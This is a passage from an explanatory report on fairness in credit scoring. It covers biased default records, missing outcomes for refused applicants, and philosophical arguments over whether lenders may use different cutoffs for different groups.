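If a lender can't measure the errors, it can at least use sensitivity analysis to calculate how large they would have to be to change its conclusions. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, applied this method to scores that predict whether offenders will commit another crime. Police records show only who was arrested again. The researchers assumed that the records were right for Black defendants but missed some white defendants who had reoffended, and asked how many unrecorded reoffenders would overturn a finding about calibration.

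In the COMPAS data from Florida, Black and white defendants with the same score were arrested again at similar rates, and the score passed a standard statistical test of calibration. In the worst case, it would fail if the records had missed just 20 white reoffenders, all with a score of eight out of ten. If the records missed at most 10% of white reoffenders at any score, the number needed rises only to 30.

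A score can also be unbiased even though it doesn't match the records. Fogliato and colleagues built a score from Pennsylvania sentencing data that clearly overestimated white offenders' risk of arrest. But if 6.9% of the white offenders who committed another crime had escaped arrest, the score could have been calibrated for reoffending. A court that adjusted it using arrest records might then have introduced a bias.

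Measures of accuracy can be just as sensitive to unrecorded reoffending. The AUC of COMPAS for white defendants was about 0.69. If 5% of all white defendants were unrecorded reoffenders, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.76, and if 12% were, anywhere from 0.51 to 0.84. The ranges are wide because the researchers assume almost nothing about who the unrecorded reoffenders are. If reoffenders of the same race were all equally likely to go unrecorded, the ranges would be narrower.

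A lender could run a similar analysis on its own decisions. If false defaults are random among group B's repayers, refusing a group B applicant with a score of *s* is a mistake when the share of those repayers with a false default exceeds 1 − *s*/0.82.

| Group B applicant's score | False defaults that would make refusal a mistake |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | More than 2.4% of repayers |
| 0.75 | More than 8.5% |
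| 0.70 | More than 14.6% |
| 0.60 | More than 26.8% |

Suppose the lender believes the share is between 5% and 12%. Whatever the exact figure, the lender should approve people in group B with scores above 0.78 and refuse those with scores below 0.72. Only people with scores in between need further review.

The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how secure the Federal Reserve Board's finding about Black borrowers is. On new accounts, if about 4% of Black borrowers who repaid, or would have repaid on equal terms, had a default on file, and nobody else did, that would explain the entire gap between Black borrowers' actual and predicted default rates. By the broadest definition of default, it would take about 14%, so the finding for new accounts is easier to overturn.

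In *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024) build uncertainty about the true outcome into the prediction by modeling how that outcome produces the record. In their example, a survey shows who has been diagnosed with diabetes, but uninsured people have to be sicker before a doctor diagnoses them. The researchers estimate from public health research how many cases go undiagnosed and raise the predicted risk for uninsured people to match. A lender could model recorded defaults in the same way, with a different chance of a false default in each group. When outside knowledge is limited, Mikhaeil and colleagues recommend checking how much the predictions change under a range of assumptions.

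### When a useful fact makes the score worse

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that when the recorded outcome is biased, adding information to a score can improve its predictions of the recorded outcome while making its predictions of the true outcome worse. Developers usually assume that more information can only improve a score.

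Their main example is again crime. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighborhood. Police there catch a larger share of offenders, so that person has probably committed fewer crimes and is less likely to commit another. But the same policing makes a future arrest more likely. A model that predicts arrests from past arrests and neighborhood will rate this person as the higher risk, when the opposite is true.

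The same thing could happen with credit. Suppose creditors in a strict area report every default, while those in a lax area report only 40%. In both areas, half the people are steady and default 10% of the time, and the other half are shaky and default 50% of the time. A lender predicts repayment from whether a person has a past default on file. The table shows the effect of adding the area to the lender's model.

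| Past record and area | True chance of repaying | Score without area | Score with area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, strict area | 76% | 83% | 76% |
| Clean, lax area | 72% | 83% | 89% |
| Past default, strict area | 57% | 64% | 57% |
| Past default, lax area | 57% | 64% | 83% |

A clean record is better evidence in the strict area, because creditors there would have reported any default, so people with clean records are slightly safer there than in the lax area. A model that doesn't use the area gives scores that are all too high, but it correctly ranks people with clean records above people with past defaults. Adding the area improves the model's predictions of the records, but the model then ranks people with a past default in the lax area above people with a clean record in the strict one.

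Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that leaving a fact out of a model is sure to help if, among people who are alike in the model's other facts, it is related to the recorded outcome in one direction and to the true outcome either in the opposite direction or not at all. The proof also assumes that the model's prediction changes linearly with the fact. The relationship with the recorded outcome is easy to check, but checking the one with the true outcome requires a clean sample or an assumption. They also prove that adding information does no harm if the records differ from the truth only by random noise unrelated to the facts in the model.

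They also found the effect in medical data. Health systems use scores to choose patients for extra care, and developers often train these scores to predict medical costs. The researchers trained one model on 150 facts about each patient and another on 128, leaving out past costs and demographic details. They then checked which patients had at least three chronic diseases the following year. Choosing patients with the smaller model enrolled more of these very sick patients and more Black patients, regardless of how many places the program had.

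Group membership can be a harmful fact of this kind. If group B lived in the strict area and group A in the lax one, a lender that used the records to set a separate cutoff for each group would make the same mistakes as the model that includes the area. It would hold group B to a higher standard because group B's creditors report more defaults. A single cutoff that approved everyone with a clean record would be more accurate.

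A lender can sometimes do better by keeping a fact and correcting for its effect on the records than by leaving it out. In the simulated crime data, Mikhaeil and colleagues got better predictions by keeping the neighborhood and modeling how it affects arrests than by dropping it. The lender in the example could do the same if it knew that creditors in the lax area report only 40% of defaults. Dividing the recorded default rates there by 0.4 would give the true rates, and using the area would then improve the lender's decisions.

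## Missing outcomes for people who were refused loans

A lender finds out who repays only among the people it approves, so cutoffs based on its own records fit those people, not everyone who asks for a loan. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) notes that developers often build the scores from approved applicants alone, too. This can leave out most applicants. *Hidden Tails* (2026) analyzes LendingClub's files for 2012, which contain 53,367 loans and 337,277 refused applications. About 46% of the applications had scores below 660, and none of those led to a loan.

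Comparisons between groups can be badly wrong if the lender used to hold one group to a stricter standard. Suppose groups A and B each have 400 applicants who would repay, 100 at each of four scores, and each score matches the applicant's true chance of repaying. In the past, loan officers approved 80% of group A at every score. In group B, they approved 80% of people with the top score but far fewer of the rest.

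| Score | Would repay, each group | Approved and repaid, group A | Approved and repaid, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| 90% | 100 | 80 | 40 |
| 85% | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| 80% | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| All | 400 | 320 | 160 |

In each group, a single cutoff of 90% would approve half of the applicants who would repay. But the lender can check this only on past borrowers. Of those who repaid, 160 of 320 in group A (50%) have scores of at least 90%, compared with 120 of 160 in group B (75%). The lender concludes that the cutoff favors group B, and equalizes the two rates by raising group B's cutoff to 95%, which 80 of the group's 160 past repayers meet. Among all applicants, though, this lowers the approval rate for group B's repayers from 50% to 25% (100 of 400), while group A's rate stays at 50%.

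### Equal opportunity among borrowers but not among applicants

In *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, Kallus and Zhou (2018) work out when this happens. They distinguish the approved population, whose outcomes the lender has, from the target population, to which the lender will apply the new rule. Hardt and colleagues' method equalizes true positive rates in the population that supplies the data, here the approved one.

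For each group, let *D* be the true positive rate among all applicants minus the true positive rate among past borrowers, both at that group's new cutoff. The lender has already made the rates among past borrowers equal, so the gap that remains among applicants is

*D_A* − *D_B*

In the example, *D_A* is zero and *D_B* is 25% − 50%, or −25 percentage points, which leaves a gap of 25 percentage points in group A's favor.

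A lender that tries to make money approves mostly people with high scores, so *D* is usually negative in both groups, and lower in the group the lender filtered more strictly. Kallus and Zhou prove that if every value of *D_A* over some range of cutoffs is above every value of *D_B* over the same range, any pair of equal-opportunity cutoffs within that range will disadvantage group B. If group A's past repayers also tend to have higher scores than group B's, the condition only has to hold for pairs in which group A's cutoff is at least as high as group B's. The same reasoning applies to people who would default, so equalized odds can also fail this way.

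The remaining gap tends to disadvantage the group that lenders disfavored before, because lenders gave its members the benefit of the doubt less often. The officers in the example approved people in group A with middling scores, and the lender's records include many who repaid. The officers approved few such people in group B, so the records are missing most of those who would have repaid. As a result, a high cutoff appears in the records to include a large share of group B's good risks.

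Stricter approval of one group doesn't cause the problem if it is equally strict at every score. If the officers had approved 40% of group B at every score, the group's repayers would be missing from the data at random, which leaves true positive rates unchanged. Kallus and Zhou prove that no gap remains when past approvals depended only on group membership.

The lender doesn't have to be prejudiced either, as Kallus and Zhou's synthetic loan example shows. They simulated 100,000 people in two groups of equal size. More bank accounts raised a person's chance of repaying, and more delinquent payments lowered it. The first group had more accounts on average, and the second had more delinquencies. The simulated lender approved each person with a probability equal to that person's chance of repaying, so it treated equally risky people alike. It still screened out more of the second group, whose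 files were worse. For every cutoff in the first group, the matching equal-opportunity cutoff for the second group was higher when calculated from approved borrowers than from all applicants. Cutoffs that gave both groups the same true positive rate among approved borrowers, at any level from 58% to 95%, gave the second group a lower rate among all applicants.

### Results on real data

Kallus and Zhou also used data on credit card applicants, comparing people under about 32 with older people. Since the data had outcomes only for accepted applicants, they treated those as the whole population and removed the tenth with the lowest incomes. Younger people tended to earn less, and enforcing equal opportunity on the remaining data disadvantaged them over a range of cutoffs. When the researchers instead removed the tenth with the lowest income per dependent, a measure almost unrelated to age,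 the older group was worse off. A lender therefore needs to know how its past decisions filtered each group to predict which group equal opportunity will disadvantage.

Their larger case study uses New York City's records of people the police stopped and searched. They trained a model to predict who was carrying an illegal weapon, then chose cutoffs so that, among the people stopped, it would wrongly target 11% of innocent people in every racial group. When they weighted the data to match the city's population by precinct and race, the estimated rate was still 11% for white people but 14% for Black people, 15% for Black Hispanic people and 20% for white Hispanic people. These estimates assume that within each precinct and race, the people the police stopped resemble those they didn't stop, which is doubtful because officers stop people who look suspicious to them.

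In lending, Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, studied 7,414 applications for personal loans from the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which funded 45% of them. To have outcomes for everyone, they simulated funding decisions and defaults from patterns in the real data. The gap in predicted risk between applicants from disadvantaged regions and other applicants looked smaller among funded applicants than among all of them. Blattner and Nelson report that differences in a credit score's accuracy between groups also tend to look smaller among approved mortgage borrowers. More data of the same kind would not help, because errors of this sort don't shrink as the sample grows, as De Paolis Kaluza, Tholeti and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are Your Fairness Metrics Accurate?*

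### When the score itself goes wrong

In the example with four scores, the score is right for everyone and the lender mismeasures only the error rates. This happens if past decisions depended only on facts that the score also uses. Among people with identical files, those who would repay then had the same chance of approval as those who wouldn't, so the repayment rate of the approved applicants is a good estimate for the refused ones. Statisticians call the refused applicants' outcomes "missing at random". In this case, a lender that only wants accurate decisions can keep its break-even cutoff, but one that wants equal opportunity will choose the wrong cutoffs.

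The score will also be wrong if loan officers used information that nobody recorded. Suppose applicants with a certain file repay at 80% on average. Half of them seem reliable in an interview and repay at 90%, while the other half repay at 70%. If officers require an 82% chance of repayment from group B, they approve only the half who seem reliable, so a model that later learns from the files estimates that group B applicants with this file repay at 90%. If the officers were lenient with group A and approved everyone with this file, the model learns the correct figure of 80%. A lender that breaks even at 82% and no longer holds interviews will now approve everyone in group B with this file and refuse everyone in group A with the same file, although the two groups are equally risky. To correct the error, the lender would have to raise group B's cutoff.

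Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, prove that this holds generally and call it bias reversal. The stricter the past standard for a group, the more favorable the model's predictions for that group become. This effect is the opposite of the one Kallus and Zhou describe because different people are missing from the records. In their loan example, the missing people are repayers with low scores, while here they are people who would have lowered the group's repayment rate. Both can happen at the same lender, and either effect could be larger.

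Bias reversal also depends on how the developer builds the model. If the model can't use group membership, the bias may reverse or persist. If the developer trains it to predict past approvals, or counts everyone who was refused as a defaulter, the model reproduces the old strictness instead. Counting refused applicants as defaulters also makes the score less accurate. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) compared ten ways of training a score, using data from Monedo, an online company that made small loans in Spain. Counting refused applicants as defaulters did worst, with an AUC of 0.67, against 0.80 for a model that ignored them.

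A lender can't tell from its data whether unrecorded information influenced past decisions, but it may know from how it made them. Kozodoi and colleagues think outcomes are more likely to be missing at random at a lender like Monedo, which automated its approvals. That assumption fails if staff override the score for reasons outside the file, or if the lender drops a fact that an earlier score used, for example because of new privacy rules.

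### Estimating how refused applicants would have repaid

**Weighting approved borrowers.** If a lender approved 40% of a certain kind of applicant, it can count each one it approved as 2.5 people. In the example, the 40 repayers in group B with scores of 90% then count as 100. The officers approved only 20% of the repayers at each lower score, so the 20 approved at each of those scores also count as 100. These weights give the correct true positive rates. Kallus and Zhou used such weights to find better cutoffs in their simulation.

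Weighting assumes that the recorded facts explain past approvals and that every kind of applicant had some chance of a loan. At LendingClub in 2012, no borrowers had scores below 660, so there was nobody in that range to weight. *Hidden Tails* adds that the company recorded some facts differently for borrowers and refused applicants. The recorded loan amount is what a refused applicant requested, but for a borrower it may be a smaller sum that the company set. At Monedo, weighting was no better than ignoring refused applicants for estimating a score's true AUC, with a typical error of about 0.13 compared with 0.12.

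De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues make the looser assumption that repayers and defaulters each consist of several overlapping types, and that selection changes only the proportions of these types. They applied the method to genetic data, so its value for lending is untested.

A lender can also train a model on approved borrowers and use it to predict outcomes for the applicants it refused, as Coston and colleagues did. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* uses a similar approach to measure gaps between groups. This approach relies on the same assumptions as weighting. The model will make predictions even for kinds of people the lender never approved, but the lender has no outcomes to check them against. Coston and colleagues' method achieved smaller gaps than a weighting method at similar accuracy. However, funding in their simulation depended only on recorded facts, so the main assumption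 was true by design.

Kozodoi and colleagues measure the new score's performance by drawing random outcomes for refused applicants based on their old scores, then averaging the results over many draws. At Monedo this cut the typical error in the estimated AUC from 0.12 to 0.01. Guessing the outcomes of carefully chosen refused applicants also improved the score itself, but only from an AUC of 0.80 to 0.82. Their tests measured overall accuracy, not gaps between groups.

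**Using other loans.** Blattner and Nelson judged refused mortgage applicants by whether they fell 90 days behind on credit cards, car loans or home-equity lines. More than 90% of mortgage applicants had at least one loan on their credit report, so few people were left out. Counting a single missed card payment as a default would have caught more of the people who default on mortgages, but also flagged many who don't. Comparing groups this way works only if trouble with other debts predicts mortgage default about equally well in each group. The researchers could check the link only among people who got a mortgage.

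Periods of easier lending provide outcomes for some people who would normally be refused. The Community Reinvestment Act of 1977 requires American regulators to periodically examine whether banks serve their local communities. Blattner and Nelson found that banks made more refinancing loans in lower-income areas in the months around an exam. Exams follow a fixed schedule, so the extra lending probably doesn't reflect better applicants. If a bank makes 10 extra loans and has 3 extra defaults, the people it would otherwise have narrowly refused default at a rate of 30%. In the mortgage data, such borrowers defaulted 1 to 6 percentage points more often than the average borrower in their group.

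This approach allows for unrecorded information, but it assumes that an exam changes defaults only by making the bank more lenient and that an exam never leads the bank to refuse someone it would otherwise have approved. Other economists have objected that regulators also consider loans made long before the exam. Blattner and Nelson answer that their method only requires examined banks to become more lenient than other banks during those months. The method shows how people who narrowly missed approval would repay, which is what a lender needs to adjust a break-even cutoff. It can't count all the creditworthy people the lender refused, so it can't supply a true positive rate.

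The lender Monedo approved 1,967 applications at random, including many it would normally have refused. Of these loans, 66% went at least three months overdue, compared with 39% of the loans it approved in the usual way. Monedo normally approved 20% to 40% of applicants, so these figures imply that 73% to 84% of the people it refused would have fallen that far behind, and the other 16% to 27% would not have.

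Lending to a random sample requires no assumption about why the lender refused people in the past, and with enough members of each group in the sample, the lender can measure each group's true positive rate directly. It is also expensive, because with the running example's gains and losses, lending to people who repay at 34% loses $48 per loan on average.

A lender that only wants to check a break-even cutoff can limit the experiment to applicants just below it. Lending to 2,500 people whose chances of repaying are spread evenly between 76% and 82% would cost the lender about $7,500 and measure the group's repayment rate to within about 1.6 percentage points. About 525 people would default, and the $7,500 doesn't include what a default costs the borrower.

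## Whether different cutoffs for different groups are fair

Amy, from group A, and Beth, from group B, apply for the same loan with the same credit score. The lender breaks even at an 82% chance of repayment. Whether it may approve one and refuse the other depends partly on how likely people with that score are to repay in each group. The table shows three possibilities. Beth's chance of repaying is the rate at which people in group B with her score repay.

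| The score and group B | Shared score | Amy's chance | Beth's chance | Single cutoff of 0.82 | Most accurate cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understates its chances | 0.80 | 80% | 86% | Refuses both | Approve only Beth |
| States them correctly | 0.80 | 80% | 80% | Refuses both | Refuse both |
| Overstates them | 0.84 | 84% | 80% | Approves both | Approve only Amy |

### Equal treatment for equal risk

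Corbett-Davies and Goel argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that decision makers should usually estimate each person's risk as accurately as they can, using group membership if it helps, and then treat similarly risky people similarly. On this view, the cutoff should be at the same risk for every group, even if the scores at the cutoff differ. If the score understates group B's chances of repaying, the lender can fairly approve Beth and refuse Amy, because Beth is more likely to repay. If the score is correct, the two are equally risky, and a lower cutoff for Beth would be unfair to Amy.

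This view conflicts with the common idea that a fair score makes each kind of mistake equally often in every group. The news organization ProPublica drew attention to that idea in 2016 with an investigation of the COMPAS risk score. Among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who were not rearrested, 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants had scores that ProPublica classed as higher risk. The company that sells COMPAS replied that the rearrest rate at each score was about the same for both races. Both findings can be true, because when base rates differ, an imperfect score that is calibrated within groups will almost always have unequal error rates. Philosophers have therefore asked which kind of equality fairness requires.

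Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, answers with an example about coins. Each person gets a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads and is randomly assigned to one of two rooms. Someone then predicts heads for each coin labeled above 50% and tails for the rest.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 12 people at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 people at 60%, 10 at 40% |
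| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Heads predicted correctly | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Tails wrongly predicted as heads | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Predictions of heads that are right | 75% | 60% |

Hedden considers the predictions perfectly fair, because nobody's room affects them and no other method could do as well. Yet they violate ten of the eleven statistical criteria Hedden examines, including equal true positive rates, equal false positive rates and equal approval rates. They satisfy only calibration within groups. Different base rates can't explain the violations, because half the coins in each room land heads.

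One fair method with unequal error rates is enough to show that fairness doesn't always require equal error rates. Hedden doesn't claim that rooms are like races. Race affects how people live and how others treat them, while the rooms in this example don't affect anything.

Long argues in *Fairness in machine learning* that people held to the same standard have no valid complaint about unequal error rates. Suppose a teacher grades two sections of a class, and in both sections 20% of the Bs go to papers that deserve an A. The first section has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B. The teacher gives 10 Bs, of which 2 are wrong, so 10% of the students who deserve an A get a B. The second section has 10 papers that deserve an A and 20 that deserve a B. The teacher gives 20 Bs, of which 4 are wrong, so 40% of the students who deserve an A get a B.

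A student in the second section who wrongly got a B can complain about the grade, but has no reason to wish to be in the first section, where the teacher would have graded the same paper in the same way. Even if the teacher graded the first section more harshly, giving 12 Bs of which 3 were wrong, its error rate would be only 15%, and the student would be better off in the second section despite its higher error rate. Beth is in a similar position if her score of 0.80 is correct and the lender refuses her, because it would also have refused her if she had belonged to group A.

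Long also suggests why equal error rates seem fair. Suppose a lender knew that 150 applicants would repay but had money for only 120 loans. It should give each of the 150 the same 80% chance of a loan, whatever their group. Equal opportunity looks like this lottery, but a real lender doesn't know who will repay and has to weigh the risk of a mistake for each applicant.

Corbett-Davies and Goel explain why error rates are a poor guide to the standard a lender uses. The standard is the risk of the last person it approves in each group, but error rates also depend on how many people are far above or below the cutoff. If many people in group B have chances of repaying close to 82%, the lender will misjudge a larger share of them than of a group made up mostly of clear cases.

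A lender could improve its error rates without changing any of its decisions. Suppose it approves 60 of the 100 people in group B who would repay. It then advertises to the group's safest members and attracts 60 more repayers, all of whom it approves. Its true positive rate rises from 60% to 75%, but the 40 people it wrongly refused still have no loan. Corbett-Davies and Goel give a similar example in which prosecutors start charging more Black people with minor drug crimes. Courts release these low-risk defendants before trial, so the false positive rate for Black defendants falls, although the policy arguably harms Black people.

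Equalizing error rates can also give both groups the wrong cutoff. Suppose courts in Broward County should detain defendants whose risk of violent reoffending is at least 25%. According to Corbett-Davies and Goel, the best way to equalize false positive rates would be to set the cutoff at 17% for one race and 31% for the other. Courts would then detain too many low-risk people in one group and release too many high-risk people in the other. When those released reoffend, their victims often come from the same community.

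People who think equal risks should be treated equally can still accept separate cutoffs on an accurate score if mistakes harm one group more than another. Long thinks, for example, that pretrial detention may do more harm to Black defendants and their communities, which might justify a higher threshold for detaining them. The justification would be this greater harm, not the group's base rate or error rate.

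### Why unequal errors might still matter

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) argues that calibration is poorly suited to measuring fairness because it concerns what people should believe. If Amy and Beth both have accurate scores of 0.80, the lender should be equally confident that each will repay. This doesn't settle how the lender should treat them, and fairness is usually about treatment.

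Hellman imagines a medical test for two groups, the Greens and the Blues. A positive result is correct about 75% of the time in both groups. But the test detects 91% of sick Greens and only 42% of sick Blues, and it wrongly flags 59% of healthy Greens and 8% of healthy Blues as sick. If a parole board used a risk score with the same error rates, its mistakes about Greens would mostly keep harmless people in prison, while its mistakes about Blues would mostly release people who reoffend.

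Hellman treats this difference as a reason to suspect that the data are biased or that the score compounds an earlier injustice, not as unfair in itself. One of her examples is a 1970s Oklahoma law that let women buy low-alcohol beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. The state defended the law by arguing that young men drove drunk more often. Justice Brennan of the Supreme Court doubted the state's arrest figures, because police might arrest reckless young men but escort young women home.

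The suspicion would be justified if the lender's odds chart understated group B's odds of repaying. In the earlier example with three scores, a single cutoff made the lender far more cautious with group B than with group A, and lowering group B's cutoff brought the groups' error rates much closer together.

The same suspicion would be mistaken in Hedden's rooms, where the predictions are fair even though the false positive rate is three times the false negative rate in room A and equal to it in room B. This example doesn't refute Hellman's view, because she treats the difference only as evidence of unfairness. Hedden also accepts that unequal errors can be such evidence, though its strength depends on how risk is spread in each group.

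Hardt and colleagues argue that the lender should bear the cost of poor prediction, which is another reason to care about error rates. The lender calls Beth as risky as Amy only because it can't tell them apart with the information it has. Beth might be certain to repay, but she can't improve the lender's predictions.

But unequal error rates don't always come from unequal information. In the Broward County data, Corbett-Davies and Goel could predict violent reoffending about as well for Black defendants (an AUC of 0.76) as for white defendants (0.75), although the false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants. They could equalize the false positive rates by discarding information about Black defendants, which lowered the AUC for that group to 0.57. A rule that penalizes lenders for unequal error rates can therefore punish them for differences that better data wouldn't remove,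 or reward them for using worse data.

The argument about who should bear the cost is more convincing where lenders have worse information about one group, as Blattner and Nelson found for minority mortgage applicants. It supports making lenders pay for better data, and perhaps accept some losses until they have it. It doesn't show that the groups' error rates should be exactly equal.

*People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) replies directly to Hedden's example. It summarizes a paper by Hertweck, Viganò, Heitz and Loi, which argues that morally distinct types of predictions need different fairness constraints. A coin's label describes that coin, but a credit score is based on how other people with similar files have behaved. Beth's chance of a loan therefore depends partly on which records lenders and bureaus have chosen to collect about people like her. She could reasonably object to those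 choices, whereas people in Hedden's rooms have no similar grounds to object because every label is correct.

A further difficulty is that Beth belongs to many groups. A score can be calibrated for women and for Black people and still overstate the risk of Black women. If fairness requires a score to mean the same thing for every group, it seems to require calibration in every group a person belongs to. If the groups can be as narrow as anyone likes, only perfect predictions meet this standard.

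### The same file or the same risk

In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen doubts that fairness requires calibration. The article is about post hoc interventions, such as separate cutoffs, which leave a biased score or judgment as it is and change what people do with it. Lippert-Rasmussen imagines a job with 500 male and 500 female applicants. Past discrimination kept women from getting the necessary experience, so 180 of the men but only 20 of the women are qualified. The hiring committee correctly judges 90% of qualified applicants and 90% of unqualified applicants, whatever their sex.

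| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Qualified | 180 | 20 |
| Judged qualified by the committee | 194 | 66 |
| Judged qualified and really qualified | 162 (84%) | 18 (27%) |

The committee's approval is much better evidence of a man's qualifications than of a woman's, so its judgments are not calibrated. But researchers who sent it identical applications under male and female names would find no discrimination. To make its approval equally good evidence for both sexes, the committee would have to favor men, and Lippert-Rasmussen finds it implausible that men could call the committee biased for not favoring them.

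Lippert-Rasmussen then argues that Long's reasoning also counts against calibration as a requirement of fairness. The committee would have judged the same application from a woman in the same way, so an unqualified man it rejected has no reason to wish he had been a woman. If this shows that unequal error rates aren't unfair in themselves, it also shows that poor calibration isn't unfair when it results from different base rates. Lippert-Rasmussen is confident that the same principle should apply to hiring committees and risk scores, but less sure which principle it should be.

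People disagree about whether a fair decision maker must give the same treatment to people with the same risk or to people with the same credit file. Suppose Amy, in group A, and Beth, in group B, have identical files, but the score understates group B's chances of repaying, and only Beth is likely enough to repay to qualify for a loan. If fairness depends on risk, the lender should approve only Beth. But if it depends on the file, Amy can object that she would have got the loan if she had belonged to group B.

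Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argue that whether different cutoffs are fair depends on who uses the score and who suffers from its mistakes. They use Lippert-Rasmussen's definition of discrimination, under which treating people worse because of their group is wrongful if, for example, many such acts leave the group worse off than others.

In their first example, a film service predicts each viewer's chance of enjoying a film. The predictions are right for women but wrong for men. A viewer gains one unit of benefit from a film they enjoy and loses one from a film they don't, so they should watch any film with a chance above 50%. Men who follow this rule watch some films they should skip and skip some they should watch, which leaves them worse off than women. Men could still be worse off if the error rates were equal. If the films recommended by mistake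 are ones that men have a 10% chance of enjoying and women a 40% chance, men lose an average of 0.8 units per mistake and women lose 0.2.

The other example is a judge who decides on parole using accurate risk scores, with separate cutoffs for men and women that equalize both error rates. The labels "high risk" and "low risk" then don't mean the same thing for both sexes. But the only harm to prisoners that Loi and Heitz count is staying in prison when they would not have reoffended. Among people who would not have reoffended, the same share of men and women suffer this harm, so Loi and Heitz conclude that neither sex is worse off and that the judge does not discriminate.

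This conclusion depends on leaving out the people who would have reoffended. Suppose 80% of the women but only 50% of the men are harmless, and the judge wrongly keeps 20% of the harmless prisoners of each sex in prison. Then 16% of all the women and 10% of all the men are wrongly kept in prison. Whether the sexes are equally well off therefore depends on whether we average over harmless prisoners or all prisoners.

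A lender is more like the judge than like the film viewers, because it makes decisions about other people. By Loi and Heitz's reasoning, the fact that approval means a different level of risk in each group doesn't by itself make separate cutoffs discriminatory. But a loan can harm the borrower, while release harms nobody in the judge example. Applicants are like the film viewers when they use their scores to decide whether to borrow. If the score overstates group B's chances of repaying, Beth may take on debt believing she has an 84% chance of repaying it when the chance is 80%. She should get the corrected figure whatever cutoff the lender uses.

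### Past injustice and present risk

The compensatory argument is that even an accurate estimate of risk can be a poor reason to refuse someone. Suppose Beth really has an 80% chance of repaying, but would have had an 85% chance if discrimination in jobs and housing hadn't left her family without savings. Refusing her a loan adds another disadvantage and may make it harder for her to build the wealth she needs to become a safer borrower. On this view, someone should make up for the part of her risk that injustice caused.

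Hellman's concern about compounding injustice is one version of this argument. In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2022) similarly calls for a move from "formal" to "substantive" fairness. Corbett-Davies and Goel reject the idea that a score is unfair merely because past discrimination helped cause the differences it measures. But they accept that different lending standards for different groups might improve the distribution of wealth in the long run. They cite a theoretical model of hiring in which separate thresholds encourage an underrepresented group to invest in education and training, eventually making the thresholds unnecessary. Loans might have a similar effect if they help people build wealth, but a model of hiring can't show that they would.

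One objection is that group membership is only a rough measure of injustice. A lower cutoff for group B would help Beth even if her family were rich, and would do nothing for Amy even if her family had suffered a similar wrong. A lender could measure disadvantage more directly using facts such as family wealth, but it would often lack the data.

Another objection is that the lender may not have caused the injustice. Hedden compares the problem to one faced by a city that charges drivers to reduce traffic. The charge takes a larger share of poor people's incomes. The city could exempt them, but Hedden thinks it would do better to charge everyone and cut poor people's taxes. If that is politically impossible, the exemption may be the next best option. In lending, a government could likewise compensate people directly or guarantee some of their loans. In the running example, lending to people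 with an 80% chance of repaying loses $2 per loan on average. A guarantee worth $2 per loan would cover that loss and let the lender approve Beth.

A loan is also an odd form of compensation, because the recipient has to pay it back. Among people with an 80% chance of repaying, one in five would default. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that default harms borrowers and that a foreclosure can lower the value of neighboring homes. If most of this harm stays within a community, a cutoff that is too generous hurts the people it was meant to help. The compensatory argument is therefore strongest for people just below the lender's break-even point, who may well benefit from a loan even though the lender loses a little money on it.

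### When accuracy requires a higher cutoff for Black applicants

Treating equal risks equally is hardest to accept when the score overstates how likely members of a group that has suffered injustice are to repay. In the Federal Reserve's data, Black borrowers defaulted more often than others with the same score. If the records are right and Beth is Black, a lender that cares only about accuracy should raise the cutoff for Black borrowers, approving Amy and refusing Beth.

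On this view, a single cutoff treats the two groups differently when the score is biased. If the score overstates group B's chances of repaying by 4 points, applicants from Amy's group need an 82% chance of repaying to meet a cutoff of 0.82, while those from Beth's group, B, need only 78%. Corbett-Davies and Goel's principle therefore favors a higher cutoff for group B, unless wider effects, such as those on the long-run distribution of wealth, outweigh it. The same reasoning supports their example of women who get lower risk scores once a court takes sex into account, though that example is easier to accept.

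Hedden considers a version of the coin example without labels, in which everyone in room A has a 10% chance of heads and everyone in room B has a 30% chance. The only way to make calibrated predictions is to use the room, and Hedden would rather use it than give up calibration. But this view is only about making predictions, and Hedden allows that it may sometimes be best to act on them with different thresholds for different groups. For example, a lender could correctly record Beth's chance as 80% and still approve her.

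Long considers using an uncorrected score equivalent to using the wrong thresholds, unless mistakes cost the groups different amounts. In the running example, suppose a default costs $82, counting the interests of both lender and borrower. A cutoff of 78% is then right for group B if a good loan is worth about $23 there, compared with $18 in group A. That could be true if Black applicants have less family wealth to fall back on when a lender refuses them. But a lack of wealth could also make default more harmful. If a default cost $100 in group B, a good loan would have to be worth about $28 there to justify the same cutoff.

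Hellman's article supports arguments on both sides. Her main remedy is to use traits such as race to make predictions more accurate, which would lower Beth's score. But her concern about compounding injustice is a reason not to refuse Beth because of that lower score.

Equal opportunity would favor Black applicants more than leaving the cutoff alone, because in the Federal Reserve's data it requires a lower cutoff for them. But equal error rates don't always favor a disadvantaged group. Long imagines officials who give money to people at high risk of rearrest. To equalize false positive rates, they would have to set a stricter standard for Black defendants and give money to fewer of them.

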